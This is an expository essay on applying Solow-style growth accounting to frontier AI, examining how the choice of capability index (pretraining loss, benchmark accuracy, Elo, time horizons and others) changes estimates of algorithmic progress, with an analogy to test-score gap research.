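# Choosing a capability output index for growth accounting of frontier AI

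## Growth accounting and what it asks of an output measure

Growth accounting divides the growth of an output into the part that comes from growing inputs and a remainder. Economists call the remainder the productivity residual, total factor productivity or the Solow residual. Robert Solow gave the method its standard form in 1957, in *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function*. He applied it to the United States between 1909 and 1949 and found that extra machines and buildings accounted for only about an eighth of the growth in output per hour of work. He attributed the other seven-eighths, the residual, to technical change.

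In recent years, researchers have applied growth accounting to frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of their time. The main input is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The output is the model's capability, and the residual is called algorithmic progress. Unlike an economy's output, capability has no agreed measure. There are at least seven candidates for the output index, the number that represents capability in the equation, and they rise at very different rates over the same years.

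### Solow's decomposition

The usual starting point is a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output:

$$Y = A\,K^{\alpha}L^{\beta}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital (equipment, buildings, software), $L$ is labour, and $A$ is a multiplier on the whole thing. Nobody observes $A$. Take logarithms, look at the change over a year, and the formula becomes a sum of growth rates:

$$g_Y = \alpha\, g_K + \beta\, g_L + g_A$$

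The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are elasticities. An input's elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. Everything in the second equation except $g_A$ is measured, so $g_A$, called the residual, is calculated by subtraction.

For a real case, take American private business outside farming in 2025. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), output grew 2.6%, capital 2.7% and labour 1.1%. The Bureau's figures imply a weight of about 0.39 on capital, which leaves 0.61 for labour:

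- Inputs: 0.39 × 2.7% + 0.61 × 1.1% ≈ 1.7%
- Residual: 2.6% − 1.7% ≈ 0.9%

(The Bureau's published residual is 0.8%; the difference is rounding.)

The Bureau weights each input by its share of total costs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) explains why this works. A cost-minimising firm buys inputs until another dollar spent on any of them would add the same amount of output. If doubling all the inputs also doubles output, each input's share of costs then equals its elasticity. A statistical agency can therefore calculate the elasticities from company accounts without having to estimate them.

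Prices also let statisticians combine different kinds of output. A tonne of steel and an hour of legal advice have no physical unit in common, but both have a price, so statisticians can add them up in dollars and then adjust for inflation. The total has a true zero (an economy that produces nothing), and a growth rate of 2.6% is the same whether output is measured in dollars or cents.

This works less well in practice. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, points out that a new smartphone is more capable as well as more expensive, and that a hospital or a law firm has no obvious unit of output. When statisticians miss an improvement in quality, they overstate inflation and so understate real output. By the equation above, any such error in $g_Y$ changes the residual by the same amount. Even when the measurement is good, the residual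 includes more than technological change. The Bureau also lists returns to scale and the movement of resources between uses among its contents.

### Capability as the output

The AI version replaces $Y$ with capability $C$ and, in its simplest form, keeps a single input, training compute $T$. Cunningham and colleagues describe the usual practice. Algorithmic progress is hard to observe directly, so researchers estimate it as the growth in capability that growth in compute does not explain, just as Solow did with technical change. The simplest model is

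$$C = A \cdot T$$

so that $A = C/T$. Here $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute that a developer needs to reach a fixed level of capability.

This model implicitly sets the elasticity of capability with respect to compute at one, so doubling compute doubles capability. Cost shares can't test that assumption, because compute is the only input and makes up 100% of the cost however much it affects capability. To estimate the elasticity instead of assuming it, researchers have to compare AI models trained with different amounts of compute, and they need a measure of capability to do that.

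*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) gives a worked example in which output is measured by the time taken to finish a task, so a percentage change has a clear meaning. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers were timed on professional tasks, each working with one of 13 language models or with none. Each year of progress in the models cut the time by about 8.3%. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a cut of about 6%, and compute was growing roughly sixfold a year, so compute accounts for about 4.8 percentage points of the yearly cut. Merali calls the remaining 3.5 points "effectively the Solow residual of AI production". They include the effects of better model designs and training, and of whatever users learned about working with chatbots. The split is uncertain, because the estimate for compute is too noisy to rule out no effect (p ≈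 0.31).

Most such studies use a test score. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, use the results of 809 language models from late 2022 to early 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. Their output measure is the log-odds of the score, $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the share of correct answers. They divide the residual into progress shared by the whole field, the advantages of particular companies, and the quirks of individual models. Training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold between the best model of the first year and the best of the last nine months, which was enough to account for the entire improvement at the frontier.

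*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) makes explicit that the residual can be expressed in two different units. The first is a multiple of compute, which measures how much less compute a developer needs this year for the same capability. This is the idea behind "effective compute", defined as training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The second is points on whatever index the researcher picked, which measure how much more capability the same compute produces.

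### Why people want the split

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) lists three debated questions that depend on algorithmic progress: how the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 model within months using less compute, when AI will match people in all areas, and whether automating AI research would lead to runaway progress.

The split matters for policy because it affects how much controlling chips can achieve. If compute drives the frontier, a country or company without it falls behind, as Mertens and colleagues conclude. They also forecast that frontier progress may slow markedly if compute growth slows. But the compute needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold over the period among the major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold with small developers included. Restricting chips would therefore do much less to keep older capabilities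 scarce than to slow the frontier.

The third argument, about acceleration, depends most directly on the size of the residual. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep speeding up by itself, with no growth in human researchers or in compute. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that pools many benchmarks, and assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. Under those assumptions, research productivity must rise by 15% for every ECI point. They roughly estimate the actual rise at 9%, which is probably on the high side, so progress would not keep accelerating by itself. But one of the estimates of algorithmic progress they list is tenfold a year for the whole of training. If that estimate replaces the assumed tripling of algorithmic efficiency and everything else stays the same, the threshold drops to about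 7%, which is below their 9% estimate.

Some estimates are higher than tenfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares the standard estimate of about threefold per year with one of 16- to 60-fold. Besides using different measures of capability, the two estimates cover different periods and stages of training. The lower one covers 2012 to 2023 and looks at pretraining, the first and largest stage, while the higher one covers 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages. It would still be useful to know how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the choice of capability measure.

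### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The standard vocabulary for measurement scales comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946). Stevens wrote it after a British scientific committee had argued for seven years, without agreement, over whether anyone can measure a sensation such as loudness. The paper classifies scales by how far one can relabel their numbers and still use them for the same purpose.

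An ordinal scale conveys only the order of its values, so any monotone transformation, a relabelling that keeps that order, preserves all of its information. A row of wax pellets that melt at different, unknown temperatures would make an ordinal thermometer. Five melted pellets indicate a higher temperature than four, but the count doesn't show whether the fifth needed another half a degree or another fifty degrees to melt.

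On an interval scale, equal differences are also meaningful. Celsius and Fahrenheit are the classic examples. The conversion between them has the form $x' = ax + b$, where $a$ changes the size of the unit and $b$ moves the zero. The steps from 10 to 20 to 30 °C are equal, and they are still equal in Fahrenheit (50, 68, 86). But the conversion changes ratios. Going from 10 to 20 °C doubles the Celsius value and raises the Fahrenheit value by 36%.

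A ratio scale has a true zero, and its values can be converted to other units only by multiplying by a constant. Temperature in kelvins is on a ratio scale, so warming from 283 K to 293 K is a 3.5% rise in any unit that starts from absolute zero. Training compute is also on a ratio scale because it is a count of operations, and counting is Stevens's foremost example of such a scale.

Claims about AI progress therefore differ in what they need from the index underneath:

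| Claim | Ordinal | Interval | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Model B is better than model A" | Meaningful | Meaningful | Meaningful |
| "This year's gain was an equal step to last year's" | No meaning | Meaningful | Meaningful |
| "Capability grew 30% a year" | No meaning | No meaning | Meaningful |
| "Progress is accelerating" | No meaning | Meaningful if it refers to growing yearly steps | Meaningful for steps or for percentages |

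The third row follows from simple algebra. Growth from $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $(y_2 - y_1)/y_1$. Converting both values with $x' = ax + b$ changes this to $a(y_2 - y_1)/(ay_1 + b)$, and the choice of $b$ can make the result almost arbitrarily large or small. The difference $y_2 - y_1$ becomes $a(y_2 - y_1)$, and $a$ cancels in the ratio of two such differences. A percentage growth rate therefore needs a scale with a true zero, while a constant yearly step needs only equal intervals.

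The last row causes the most confusion because "accelerating" can mean either that the steps are getting larger or that the percentage growth rate is rising. An index that goes from 100 to 112 to 125 is accelerating in the first sense (steps of 12, then 13) but slowing in the second (12%, then 11.6%). Only the first sense is meaningful on an interval scale.

Solow's equation is in percentages, and so is the definition of elasticity, which puts both on the demanding side of the table. Stevens is explicit that logarithms are proper only on ratio scales. There is a weaker form of the accounting, though, that takes the logarithm of compute and leaves capability alone:

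$$\Delta C = b \cdot \Delta \log_{10} T + \text{residual}$$

Here $b$ is the number of index points that a tenfold increase in compute adds, and the residual is also measured in points. This version requires only an interval scale for $C$.

Growth accounting also seems to suit computing rather well. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) starts from a Solow-style production function and examines chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. Economists usually expect a power law, in which a given percentage increase in input always brings the same percentage increase in output, but the paper found that exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear gains. Chess programs improved by 37.6 rating points a year while their computing power grew 38% a year, and each tenfold increase in power was associated with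 a gain of 242 points. Growth of 38% is 0.14 of a tenfold step, so computing accounts for about 34 points a year, leaving a residual of fewer than 4 for everything else. This may overstate the contribution of hardware, because algorithms improved over the same decades and a correlation across programs can attribute their gains to faster machines. Doubling every rating and adding a thousand would not change compute's share of the gain, but a rescaling that stretches some gaps more than others can change the residual itself.

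An index can still be useful even if nobody has shown that its intervals are equal. Stevens thought that most of the scales psychologists used effectively were ordinal and that, strictly speaking, they should not be averaged. But he saw that averaging them often gave useful results, and he did not want to ban it. Conclusions go wrong to the extent that the intervals are unequal, so the usefulness of an AI index depends on how unequal its intervals might be and whether that could overturn the claim being made.

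### The candidates

Researchers have used, or could use, each of these as the output index:

- Pretraining loss is the average error a model makes when it predicts the next fragment of a text.
- Benchmark accuracy is the share of a fixed set of test questions that a model gets right, which some researchers restate as log-odds.
- A latent index, such as the ECI, is a single ability number that a statistical model infers from scores on many benchmarks.
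- An Elo rating, as in chess, comes from head-to-head contests, and the gap between two ratings gives the expected share of wins.
- A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%.
- Compute-equivalent units express an improvement as the factor by which compute would have to rise under the old method to match it.
- Prices track what a buyer pays for a fixed level of performance; Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports a fall of more than tenfold in the price per token (a word or piece of a word) between April 2023 and March 2025.

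## How a change of scale changes the residual

Most of the candidate indices rank models in roughly the same order but space them differently, and growth rates depend on that spacing. So two researchers using different indices can agree on how models rank and still disagree about whether progress is speeding up, or about how much of it came from better algorithms.

### Growth rates on two scales

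Suppose one researcher measures capability as $Y$ and another as $Z = h(Y)$, where $h$ is an increasing function, so a better model gets a higher number on both scales. When $Y$ changes by a small amount, $Z$ changes by $h'(Y)$ times that amount. Dividing by the level of $Z$ turns this into a growth rate:

$$g_Z = \frac{h'(Y)\,Y}{h(Y)}\; g_Y$$

The fraction, $m(Y)$ for short, is the percentage by which $Z$ rises when $Y$ rises by 1%. It usually depends on the level of $Y$, and then a trend that is steady on one scale is not steady on the other. Here is what happens to a capability $Y$ that grows by 10% every year:

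| New scale | $m(Y)$ | Growth of $Z$ |
|---|---|---|
| $Z = 5Y$ | 1 | 10% every year |
| $Z = Y^2$ | 2 | About 20% every year |
| $Z = Y + 100$ | $Y/(Y+100)$ | About 5% when $Y$ is 100, climbing towards 10% |
| $Z = \ln Y$ | $1/\ln Y$ | About 2% when $Y$ is 100, falling towards zero |
| $Z = e^Y$ | $Y$ | About 10% when $Y$ is 1 and 20% when $Y$ is 2, rising without limit |

Only power functions, $Z = cY^k$, keep a steady growth rate steady, because a constant $m$ means that $\ln Z$ is a straight line in $\ln Y$. They still change the rate unless $k = 1$. The formula also requires positive numbers on both scales. Log-odds are negative for any score below 50%, so their percentage growth rate is meaningless there. A researcher who wants growth rates has to use the odds, $p/(1-p)$, instead.

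Often both scales are reasonable. Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. The chess programs that Thompson, Ge and Manso studied gained 37.6 rating points a year. Since 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in the odds, their strength grew about 24% a year. Their progress can accurately be described as linear in rating or exponential in strength.

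In a more extreme example from Ord, the average time between a system's failures goes to infinity at some date, but its reliability, the percentage of answers it gets right, only reaches 100% on that date. Taking logarithms, by contrast, preserves a forecast of that kind of explosion, because if a quantity goes to infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm. It may not preserve a forecast of faster-than-exponential growth, because the logarithm of a doubly exponential curve is an ordinary exponential.

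### From growth rates to residuals

Compute's contribution, the part that a researcher subtracts to get the residual, depends on an elasticity, and a change of scale alters that too. If 1% more compute raises $Y$ by $\varepsilon_Y$ percent, it raises $Z$ by $m(Y)\,\varepsilon_Y$ percent, so $m(Y)$ factors out of the whole calculation:

$$g_Z - \varepsilon_Z\, g_T = m(Y)\,\big(g_Y - \varepsilon_Y\, g_T\big)$$

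If an analyst estimates the elasticity on the same scale as the output and at the same level of capability, the residual has the same sign on every scale, and compute explains the same share of the growth. The residual's size and trend still depend on the scale. Dividing the residual by the elasticity cancels $m(Y)$, so measuring algorithmic progress in units of compute removes this dependence.

In practice, researchers may hold one elasticity constant over several years, or borrow it from a study with a different output measure. If they use a value $\bar\varepsilon$ where the true one is $\varepsilon_Z$, the calculated residual is off by

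$$(\varepsilon_Z - \bar\varepsilon)\, g_T$$

A fixed error makes the residual too large or too small by the same amount every year if compute grows at a constant rate. An error that changes as models improve gives the residual a false trend. A large enough error of either kind can reverse the residual's sign.

### An example with constant progress

A hypothetical developer trains a new model every year. Training compute grows at a constant 4x a year and algorithmic efficiency at a constant 3x, so effective compute grows 12x a year. On some benchmark, the log-odds of the score rise by 2 for each tenfold increase in effective compute, and the first model's log-odds are −4, an accuracy of 1.8%. A twelvefold increase is 1.08 tenfold steps, so the log-odds rise by a constant 2.16 a year.

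Now an analyst takes accuracy as the output and assumes its elasticity with respect to compute is always 0.5. Growth here means the change in the natural logarithm, because the yearly changes are large (0.69 is a doubling). Compute's contribution is then 0.5 × ln 4 = 0.69 every year. The last two columns of the table show the calculation with the true elasticity, averaged over each year.

| Year | Accuracy | Growth | Residual with elasticity fixed at 0.5 | True elasticity | Residual with true elasticity |
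|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% → 13.7% | 2.03 | +1.34 | 0.82 | +0.90 |
| 2 | 13.7% → 57.9% | 1.44 | +0.75 | 0.58 | +0.64 |
| 3 | 57.9% → 92.2% | 0.47 | −0.23 | 0.19 | +0.21 |
| 4 | 92.2% → 99.0% | 0.07 | −0.62 | 0.03 | +0.03 |

With the fixed elasticity, algorithms seem to improve for two years, more slowly in the second, and then get worse for two. Converting the residuals into units of compute, by dividing each by 0.5 and undoing the logarithm, doesn't fix this. Algorithmic efficiency actually grows 3-fold every year, but the converted residuals show it growing 14.5-fold in the first year and 4.5-fold in the second, then falling by 36% in the third and 71% in the fourth.

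Accuracy responds less and less to compute as it nears 100%. A small rise in the log-odds raises the logarithm of accuracy by $(1-p)$ times as much, and each unit of $\ln T$ adds 2/ln 10 ≈ 0.87 to the log-odds. The elasticity of accuracy is therefore $0.87\,(1-p)$. It falls from 0.85 for the first model to 0.01 for the last, and it equals the analyst's constant of 0.5 only at an accuracy of 42%. Below 42% the analyst credits compute with too little, and above it with too much. A different constant would only change the accuracy at which the error switches direction.

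With the true elasticity, the residual is positive every year, and algorithms account for the same 44% of the growth. But the residual still shrinks almost thirtyfold because accuracy is approaching its maximum. The residuals are correct, but their decline does not mean that algorithmic progress slowed. Dividing each residual by that year's elasticity gives 1.10, which is ln 3.

The elasticity estimate also has to be up to date. If the analyst measures the elasticity correctly at the start of each year and uses that value for the whole year, the third-year residual is −0.04, which has the wrong sign.

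With the odds as output, these difficulties disappear. The odds grow by 2.16 a year, their elasticity is 0.87 at every level, compute contributes 1.20, and the residual is a constant 0.95. Dividing 0.95 by 0.87 gives ln 3 again. A constant elasticity is harmless here only because the example makes the odds a power function of effective compute. If one scale has this property, only powers of that scale share it. With real data, nobody knows in advance which scale has it, so assuming a constant elasticity means making an assumption about the scale.

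Borrowing an elasticity can cause an error that is harder to spot, because the resulting series can look steady. If the analyst takes the 0.5 from a study of accuracy and uses it with the odds, the residual is 1.47 every year, which converts to algorithmic progress of about 19x a year instead of 3x. Applying the 0.87 from the odds to accuracy gives 2.6x in the first year, when the odds and the accuracy are still almost equal, then 1.3x in the second year and apparent decline after that.

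### Elasticities in published work

A published elasticity is hard to interpret without its scale. Cunningham and colleagues put the elasticity of capability with respect to training compute at about 6.5. The number is large because they define capability as $e^{\text{ECI}}$, the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index. With this definition, an elasticity of 6.5 means that each 2.7-fold increase in compute adds 6.5 ECI points, or about 15 points per tenfold increase. If the ECI itself is the output, the same relationship gives an elasticity of 0.04 at a score of 150. Adding 100 to every score, which an interval scale allows, would lower that to 0.03.

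Cunningham and colleagues point out that the elasticity of 6.5 depends on their choice of scale, but that their condition for self-sustaining acceleration does not. The condition multiplies this elasticity by a second one, which measures how much research effort responds to capability. If Epoch AI doubled every ECI score, the first elasticity would become 13, but research effort would respond half as much to each point, so the product would stay the same.

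The cancellation works only if both elasticities refer to the same scale, which is difficult to arrange. The research elasticity depends partly on how much a more capable AI researcher is worth compared with more copies of the existing one. The available figure comes from dividing one study's result by another's, and the two studies used different tasks and different generations of models.

The same paper also defines a superelasticity, which measures how the 6.5 changes as algorithms improve. The best guess is that it is close to zero, because the ECI has risen in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of compute over many orders of magnitude. This result depends on how the ECI is scaled as well as on AI progress. On the accuracy scale of the example above, the corresponding number is far below zero, though the underlying progress is just as regular.

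Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, come closer to estimating the elasticity on the scale of their output, the time horizon. They compare models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms stay the same and the compute varies, and find that 1% more compute goes with a time horizon about 0.45% longer. They then divide the yearly growth of the frontier's time horizon by this elasticity and subtract the growth of compute. This leaves algorithmic progress of about 3.5x a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9x to 37x.

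The estimate is very sensitive to the elasticity, a small and uncertain number that the calculation divides by. If the horizon doubles every seven months, lowering the elasticity from 0.45 to 0.40 raises the estimate from 3.5x to about 5x. The calculation also applies one elasticity to the whole period from 2019 to 2025, although that elasticity comes from only two model families. And the calculation still relies partly on other benchmarks, because the Qwen models' time horizons are inferred from their scores on those benchmarks.

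Whitfill and colleagues also test a version in which the elasticity varies with compute. It fits slightly better, and the elasticity falls as compute grows. In their forecast for a scenario based on OpenAI's projections, in which the growth of its compute eventually slows, the arrival of week-long time horizons is delayed by two years if the elasticity is constant and by seven if it falls.

### The same problem in children's test scores

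Education researchers faced this problem earlier. In the 2000s, the economists Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt reported that Black and white American children start kindergarten with fairly similar reading scores and that the gap widens sharply over the next few years. The timing matters for policy because a gap that opens after children start school may have causes inside the schools. Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, asked whether the gap would still widen if the scores were relabelled.

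They start with a toy example, a test of three skills that children always learn in the same order. One Black child has mastered no skills and another has mastered two. One white child has mastered one skill and another has mastered two. A year later, each child has learned one more skill. If all the skills count equally, the gap in average scores is about 0.6 standard deviations in both years. If the second skill counts for almost nothing, the gap falls from 1.15 to zero. If it counts for almost everything, the gap grows from zero to 1.15.

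Bond and Lang tested this on reading scores from two national surveys. One used the Peabody Individual Achievement Test (PIAT) and had about 2,800 scores in each grade. The other, the Early Childhood Longitudinal Study (ECLS-K), had scores for 11,414 children. They defined the gap as the white average minus the Black average, divided by the standard deviation of all scores in that grade. They then searched by computer for the sixth-degree polynomial transformations that made the gap grow least and most between kindergarten and third grade, rejecting any that changed the order of the scores.

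| Test and scale | Gap in kindergarten | Gap in third grade | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIAT, original scale | 0.25 | 0.61 | +0.36 |
| PIAT, least growth | 0.24 | 0.06 | −0.18 |
| PIAT, most growth | 0.05 | 0.63 | +0.58 |
| ECLS-K, original scale | 0.40 | 0.75 | +0.35 |
| ECLS-K, least growth | 0.46 | 0.51 | +0.05 |
| ECLS-K, most growth | 0.11 | 0.75 | +0.64 |

The same children's answers are thus compatible with a gap that nearly vanishes by third grade and with one that barely exists until school begins. The search could produce such different results because kindergartners and third-graders hardly overlap on the scale. In the ECLS-K, about 95% of the children entering kindergarten scored below the lowest third-grade score, so a transformation could stretch the gap in one grade and leave the other almost unchanged. Frontier models a few years apart also overlap little, so a transformation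 could have much the same effect on the gaps between them.

These are worst cases, and the extreme scales are oddly shaped, like staircases with long flat stretches where very different scores count as nearly equal. Bond and Lang agree that the resulting range is too wide to be useful, but they don't think the shapes are absurd. If young children differ mainly in whether they can recognise letters, recognise words and understand a text, a staircase-shaped scale may be about right.

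They also tried a milder change, keeping the children's rank order fixed and changing only the spacing between ranks, from that of the kindergarten scores to that of the third-grade scores. The ECLS-K gap still grew by 0.09 or 0.13 standard deviations, depending on which grade's rank order they kept. On the original scale it grew by 0.35, so between a quarter and just over a third of that growth could come from spacing alone. This seems like stronger evidence than the extremes, because it uses only spacings that the test produced.

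Bond and Lang showed their paper to specialists in educational measurement, one of whom reported that colleagues' reactions were divided between "that is deeply disturbing" and "that cannot be important". Both reactions have some basis. Bond and Lang quote Thorndike, a leading figure in testing, who warned in 1966 that unequal intervals usually do little harm in rough studies of how two things are related, but matter a good deal more for something as fragile as a change in scores. A productivity residual is even more fragile because it is a change minus another estimate.

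People who defend interval scales usually appeal to item response theory, a method that estimates each child's ability and each question's difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, one more unit of ability raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 1, whatever the question. A minority of specialists regard this as a true interval scale. According to Bond and Lang, most accept a 1975 argument by Frederic Lord, one of the theory's founders. Lord argued that if you transform the ability scale by any increasing function and adjust the link function (the assumed curve relating ability to the chance of a correct answer) to compensate, the model fits the data exactly as well as before.

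Von Hippel and Hamrock (2016) offer a more practical defence in *Do Test Score Gaps Grow Before, During, or Between the School Years?* They accept that poor scales have distorted many findings, and conclude that researchers should use better ones. The early ECLS-K releases reported an estimate of how many questions in the whole pool a child would get right. Few of those questions were easy and many were of medium difficulty, so this count rises slowly with ability at first and then steeply. Better-off children reach the steep part sooner and seem to pull away. Between the start of kindergarten and the end of first grade, the gap between children who did and did not qualify for subsidised school meals grew on this count but shrank on the ability scale from item response theory.

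This weakens Bond and Lang's result somewhat, because their ECLS-K scores were of the older kind. Some of the fragility they found may come from a scale that few researchers would now choose. Von Hippel and Hamrock also compared three datasets with different tests. The conclusion that held up best was that gaps form mainly before children start school and grow relatively little afterwards. A finding that recurs across several reasonable scales deserves more confidence than one that appears only on a particular scale.

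But choosing the better scale is not always easy, and intuition may not settle the question. In 1985 the publisher of the California Achievement Test switched to item response theory. The spread of scores had at least doubled between first and eighth grade on the old forms, but it shrank on the new ones. Critics thought this defied common sense, since older pupils in honours and remedial classes must be further apart than first-graders who share a classroom. Defenders replied that no gap could be greater than the one between a first-grader who reads and one who doesn't know the alphabet.

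Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, adds that it is hard to confirm the conditions under which item response theory would give equal intervals, and that a scale which meets them may still not capture what researchers mean by achievement. Nielsen warns in *Achievement Gap Estimates and Deviations from Cardinal Comparability* that without equal intervals, even the sign of a measured change in a gap can be wrong. In *The Black–White Education Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7* (2018), Bond and Lang tied each score to an outcome outside the test, the average education that children with that score eventually completed, and found no racial component in how the gap evolved.

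## Pretraining loss

A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts. The loss falls smoothly as compute grows, which makes it attractive as an output index. But the index's growth rate depends on the lowest loss any model could reach, which researchers can only estimate.

### What the loss measures

At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss uses only the probability of the token that actually came next:

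$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the text and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to token $i$, given the tokens before it. The full name of $L$ is cross-entropy loss. It is measured in nats per token with natural logarithms and in bits per token with base-2 logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Researchers often report the perplexity, $e^L$ with $L$ in nats, instead. A loss of 2.0 nats per token is a perplexity of about 7.4, roughly equivalent to spreading probability evenly over 7.4 tokens.

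Loss falls as capability grows. Small differences in loss add up over a text. If one model has a loss of 2.0 and another 1.9, the second gives a typical 100-token passage about 22,000 times the probability that the first does ($e^{0.1 \times 100}$).

Pretraining loss is formally a ratio scale. Zero means the model predicted every token with certainty, and converting nats to bits only multiplies by a constant. But no model could reach zero on ordinary text, because a sentence can usually continue in several ways.

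### The scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted this formula to their losses:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

- $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
- $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data.
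- $E$ is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for an ideal predictor. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text, meaning its inherent unpredictability.
- $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. $A$ sets how large this term is and $\alpha$ how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
- $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss from limited training, with $B$ and $\beta$ playing the same roles for data.

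Training compute $T$ is roughly $6ND$ operations. If a developer divides it between parameters and data in the best way, the formula implies

$$L - E \;\propto\; T^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

The reducible loss, $L - E$, is a power function of compute, so its elasticity is constant, like that of the odds in the earlier example. The elasticity of total loss is the same exponent multiplied by $(L-E)/L$, which shrinks towards zero as models approach the floor. Reducible loss is therefore the better output index if the law holds, but it requires a value for $E$.

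### Two estimates of the floor

Hoffmann and colleagues put $E$ at 1.69. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, got 1.82 from part of the same data. They recovered 240 of the training runs from a chart in the original paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. The two estimates differ by only 7%, but they matter a great deal for growth. Here is a fall in loss from 2.0 to 1.9, with growth again meaning the change in the natural logarithm:

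| Scale | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 2.0 | 1.9 | 5% |
| Perplexity | 7.4 | 6.7 | 10% |
| Reducible loss if $E$ = 1.69 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 39% |
| Reducible loss if $E$ = 1.82 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 81% |

The higher estimate is probably better. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped before it found the best values. The original fit also implied that a developer should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected fit gives about 20, which matches the original team's other two methods and the model it built.

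Even so, the new estimate has a standard error of 0.03. Moving $E$ by that much in either direction changes the 81% to 65% or 110%.

Converting the residual to units of compute might seem to remove the problem, since the dependence on scale then cancels. It does cancel if someone has measured how much compute the old algorithms need to go from 2.0 to 1.9. Usually nobody has, and the analyst extrapolates with the fitted law. Suppose the loss fell from 2.0 to 1.9 while developers increased compute tenfold:

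| | Original fit ($E$ = 1.69) | Corrected fit ($E$ = 1.82) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the output | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Elasticity, $\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$ | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Contribution of compute | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Residual | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Residual as a multiple of compute | 1.2x | 9.5x |

Algorithms account for 8% of the progress under the first fit and about half under the second. Both estimates are extrapolations because the original chart's colour scale stopped at 2.0.

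Better curve-fitting software would help only partly. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the standard procedure to four published sets of training runs, including the 240 recovered ones. They then searched for other parameter values that matched the data at least as well, and compared the predictions far beyond the largest run. Depending on the dataset, estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of that difference arose because the standard procedure had missed the best fit, in one case by a wide margin. But in an artificial dataset, two fits that were both within 1% of the best possible still gave estimates that differed 75-fold.

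### Growth accounting with loss

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is the main growth accounting on this scale and the source of the standard estimate of about threefold progress a year. Its dataset covers some 400 models from 2012 to 2023, with perplexities on two versions of a dataset of Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. About 231 of the models had all the information the analysis needed.

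They modelled better algorithms as if they enlarged the inputs:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{\alpha'(Y-Y_0)} \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{\beta'(Y-Y_0)}$$

Here $Y$ is the publication date, $Y_0$ is a reference year, and $\alpha'$ and $\beta'$ are the yearly growth rates of efficiency in using parameters and data. Ho and colleagues put effective parameters and effective data into the scaling law and fitted this augmented law to all the models at once. They tried about 90 versions and chose among them by how well each predicted models left out of the fit.

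In the preferred version, the data term falls by 0.040% for every 1% of extra data and by about 3.6% every year. A year of progress is therefore equivalent to adding 0.036/0.040 = 0.90 to the logarithm of data, or using about 2.5 times as much data. The same calculation for parameters gives 0.004/0.068 = 0.06. Compute is proportional to $N$ times $D$, so the two rates add up to 0.96, which means the compute needed for a given loss falls 2.6-fold a year. The published figure, the median after refitting the model to resampled data, is slightly higher at 2.7-fold a year. This is equivalent to halving the compute needed every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

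The data determine the total much better than the two efficiency rates that make it up. When resampling raised one rate, it tended to lower the other, and neither is statistically significant alone. The method also can't separate better algorithms from better training text, since both reduce the amount of data a developer needs.

In a simpler calculation, Ho and colleagues also measured how quickly the compute needed to match each of three well-known models fell. The halving time was 14.9 months for Megatron-LM's level of loss, 5.9 months for GPT-2's and 6.9 months for Gopher's. They preferred the statistical model partly because these results depend so much on the level of loss.

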